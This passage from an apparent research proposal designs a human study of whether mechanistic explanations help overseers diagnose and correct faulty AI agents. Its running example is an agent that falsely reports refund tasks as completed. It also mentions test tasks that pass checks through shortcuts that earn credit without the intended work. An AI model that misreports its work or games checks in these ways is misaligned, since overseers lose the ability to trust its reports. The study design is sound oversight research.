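- **Label and placebo.** A paragraph of the same length and technical difficulty describes how the model processes any conversation. It is true but has no bearing on the cause.

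No display recommends a correction, since participants could copy it. In the attribution and mechanistic groups, one diagnosis in five points to the wrong cause. The main comparison uses only correct labels, because when a label is wrong, any second opinion would help, even in the one-cause set. The team can test mislabelled failures separately.

The success rates can be calculated from the shares on the information sheet, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from being given them. If the group given the success rates outperforms the label group, people have trouble using the shares to make a choice, and an overseer could benefit from having the rates calculated in advance.

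Two more groups would be worth adding. One would see the label and a one-sentence result from a counterfactual test, such as "When the tool returned a clear error, false completions fell from 27 in 30 runs to 2." This sentence gives the cause without internal detail, so including this group would show whether a mechanistic account helps beyond identifying the cause. Zhong and colleagues recommend comparing internal tools with outside testing on the same budget, so the team should spend as much on these tests as on producing the accounts. The other group would see a random heatmap, because random shading gave Lai and Tan's participants about two thirds of the benefit of real shading.

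In the first round, people who know the planted causes should write the mechanistic accounts. If these accounts don't help, better tools for producing them won't either. If they do help, a second round can replace them with the output of real tools. If only the second round gives a poor result, the tools can't yet supply information people could use. In both rounds, the team should develop its displays on failures separate from those in the test, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they tuned their tools on 12 of their 56 models.

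### Scoring the corrections

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a measure called debugging utility:

P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation).

This is a good starting point, but it ignores the damage a correction does and the resources it uses. Retraining, for example, might fix the most errors and still be a bad choice.

The team can score each correction on 100 new conversations that the faulty agent gets wrong and 100 that it gets right. A correction earns one point for each failure it repairs and loses two for each correct conversation it breaks. It also pays a fixed charge of 2 points for rewriting the prompt, 5 for repairing the tool or 20 for retraining. For a false completion caused by a tool, the results might be:

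| Correction | Repaired | Broken | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Repair the tool | 80 | 1 | 5 | 73 |
| Retrain | 45 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

A choice is correct if it has the highest score. With four faulty agents for each of the nine combinations, the team would need 28,800 runs (36 × 4 × 200) to try all three corrections and a plain rerun. The plain rerun shows how many outcomes change by chance. The team can finish all these runs before any participant arrives.

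The new conversations should keep the suspected trigger but change the product, the customer and the format. Huang and colleagues built such "sibling" tasks to test explanations of agents' failures. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 48 described an error that never recurred in a sibling task. Only 20 described an error that recurred in at least two thirds of the sibling tasks, with three or more tested. An explanation can fit the original failure and still be a poor basis for changing the whole system.

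The scoring program also needs checking. When Huang and colleagues generated test tasks automatically, 638 of 1,451 attempts passed the basic checks but failed a closer review. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. In the proposed study, a correction could appear to eliminate false completions only because it stopped the agent from mentioning refunds at all.

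Orgad and colleagues want researchers to check unrelated abilities too, and to compare interpretability-based fixes with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning. The three listed corrections are all ordinary. To test whether a mechanistic account leads to new fixes, the study could ask participants to describe another correction after making their choice, such as switching off a feature named in the account. Engineers who don't know which group a proposal came from would then carry out a random sample of the proposals and score the results in the same way.

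The team should also record how long each decision takes and how much each diagnosis costs to produce.

### What participants need to know

Participants who don't know how the researchers will judge their choices have to guess which choice is best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants in the other 29 may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

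Hullman recommends giving participants the whole decision problem. In the refund study, the information sheet would list the three corrections, the causes behind each label with their shares, each diagnosis's error rate, the points for repairs and breakages, and the charges. Participants should be paid according to the same score that the researchers analyse.

The researchers should report how often participants made the best choice given what they had seen, as well as how well the chosen corrections worked, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. For example, a participant who knows only that a failure in the mixed set is a false completion should usually rewrite the prompt, but will be wrong half the time.

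Participants should also state how likely they think each cause is. If their beliefs are right but their choices are wrong, they need help choosing and not a better diagnosis. To reward honest answers, the team can use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. One such rule for three causes is

2p − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the stated probabilities and p is the one given to the true cause. Someone who believes the probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent can expect 0.38 points by reporting them, and 0 by claiming to be certain of the likeliest cause.

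After each choice, participants rate their confidence in it and how well the diagnosis explained the failure. The researchers can then compare these ratings with how well the corrections worked. If the placebo raises the explanation ratings as much as the mechanistic account does but doesn't improve corrections, a high rating is weak evidence that a diagnosis is useful.

Participants should practise on a few cases with feedback, then make their scored choices without it. Hullman and colleagues note that feedback during the scored choices would teach participants about the causes as they went, so they would have more information for later choices than for earlier ones.

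### How many people it would take

In the mixed set, a rise from 50 to 60 percent correct choices would mean that people had gained a third of the 30 points available from a mechanistic account. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

independent decisions.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the team must multiply the sample size calculated for independent decisions by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,115 decisions, or 56 people, and the six groups need 336 people. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the number per group to 93 people, so the team should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

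All 20 decisions in this calculation come from the mixed set. Each person can make another 10 in the one-cause set, where the aim is to show that labels and accounts do about equally well. A non-significant difference wouldn't show that, since small studies often miss real differences. If both groups score about 80 percent, the team needs about 275 independent decisions per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the groups are within 10 points of each other. With the same correlation, 560 decisions by 56 people are equivalent to about 295 independent ones.

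The decisive test is whether accounts have a larger advantage over labels in the mixed set than in the one-cause set. This test is less sensitive than a test of either advantage alone, because it compares two estimates that each have their own error. With 56 people per group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points between the two advantages.

Six groups also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and some would probably look significant by chance. The team should choose its main comparisons in advance, such as accounts against labels, accounts against the placebo, and labels with success rates against labels alone. Correcting for three comparisons raises the requirement to 75 people per group, or 450 in total. If each person made 30 decisions at three minutes per decision and earned $100 an hour, participants' pay would total about $67,500.

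### What could spoil the result

**The task might be too easy.** Guo and colleagues advise calculating the best achievable score first, then running a pilot without explanations. If people in the pilot already choose correctly 75 percent of the time in the mixed set, a diagnosis that is right 80 percent of the time can add little. If they instead do worse than they would by always rewriting the prompt, a diagnosis may appear to help only because it reminds them which cause is most common.

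If every diagnosis in the study were right, participants could succeed by always trusting the display, and the study couldn't show whether they notice a bad diagnosis. Including wrong diagnoses lets the researchers measure the benefit of a right diagnosis and the harm of a wrong one separately. The one-cause set is especially useful for this because a wrong diagnosis there contradicts the information sheet, so anyone who follows the diagnosis has trusted it over better evidence.

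**Novices might not be good substitutes for experts.** Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the field where a model is used, or the reverse. The study should recruit developers who maintain AI agents, and assign interpretability specialists separately so that each group has the same number. If the team can't find 450 developers, it could keep only the label, placebo and mechanistic groups, which need 225. Crowdworkers would be easier to recruit, but they would need to learn what retraining is before they could choose it.

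**AI auditors might not be good substitutes for people.** A study with AI auditors would be quicker, but *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated participants' behaviour changes with the persona in the prompt, the wording, the order of the options and the response format. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) notes another problem from earlier work, that simulated participants can be more accurate than real people. That paper uses simulated participants to improve a study before people take part, by checking their reasoning for signs that they have misunderstood a question. They could test the information sheet in the same way.

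**Past success rates might be out of date.** *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gave two generations of Gemini Flash the same guidance on a computer security task. The guidance helped Gemini 2.5 Flash reach a checkpoint but made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to reach it. To test for this, the study could end with ten decisions about an updated agent for which training causes half the failures and the prompt only a fifth. Participants who followed the old success rates would be right 20 percent of the time, while those who followed the accounts would still be right 80 percent of the time if the accounts' error rate hadn't changed. Participants wouldn't know the new shares, so these decisions could show which diagnosis still works but not who reasoned badly.

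### What each pattern of results would favour

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| Accounts beat labels and the placebo in the mixed set, and match labels in the one-cause set | An overseer needs the cause when a label covers several |
| Labels with success rates match accounts in the mixed set and after the update | Trials of corrections are enough |
| Attributions match accounts | Pointing to the right part of the input is enough |
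| A one-sentence counterfactual result matches accounts | The cause matters, but the internal detail doesn't |
| The placebo matches accounts, and both beat labels | Extra text changes people's behaviour whatever its content |
| Accounts raise satisfaction but not success | People overestimate how much accounts help them |

Attributions might help as much as mechanistic accounts for only some causes of failure. When an instruction or a tool message is responsible, the shading can point to it. A cause in training isn't in the transcript, so people would have to infer it from the lack of a clear cause there. If attributions were less helpful only for these failures, a developer who can retrain the model would have more reason to want a mechanistic account than an engineer who can only edit the prompt.

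If accounts do better in the mixed set, that would show that people can use causal information, but not how often they need it. The team chose the 50, 30 and 20 percent shares, and the causes behind real labels may be less mixed. Suppose the prompt caused 90 percent of false completions, and tools and training caused 5 percent each. Suppose also that an account is right 80 percent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two causes. When the account identified a tool as the cause, the prompt would still be more than twice as likely to be the cause (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). The overseer should then rewrite the prompt whichever cause the account gives, so the account would have no value for this choice.

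Defenders of labels could therefore be right about most everyday failures even if accounts did better in the mixed set. To find out, the team would have to measure how mixed real labels are by investigating a few hundred natural failures with counterfactual tests. With Karvonen and colleagues' method, 300 investigations would cost at most about $600. If no prompt edit could explain a failure, the team would need to examine the tools and the training more closely.
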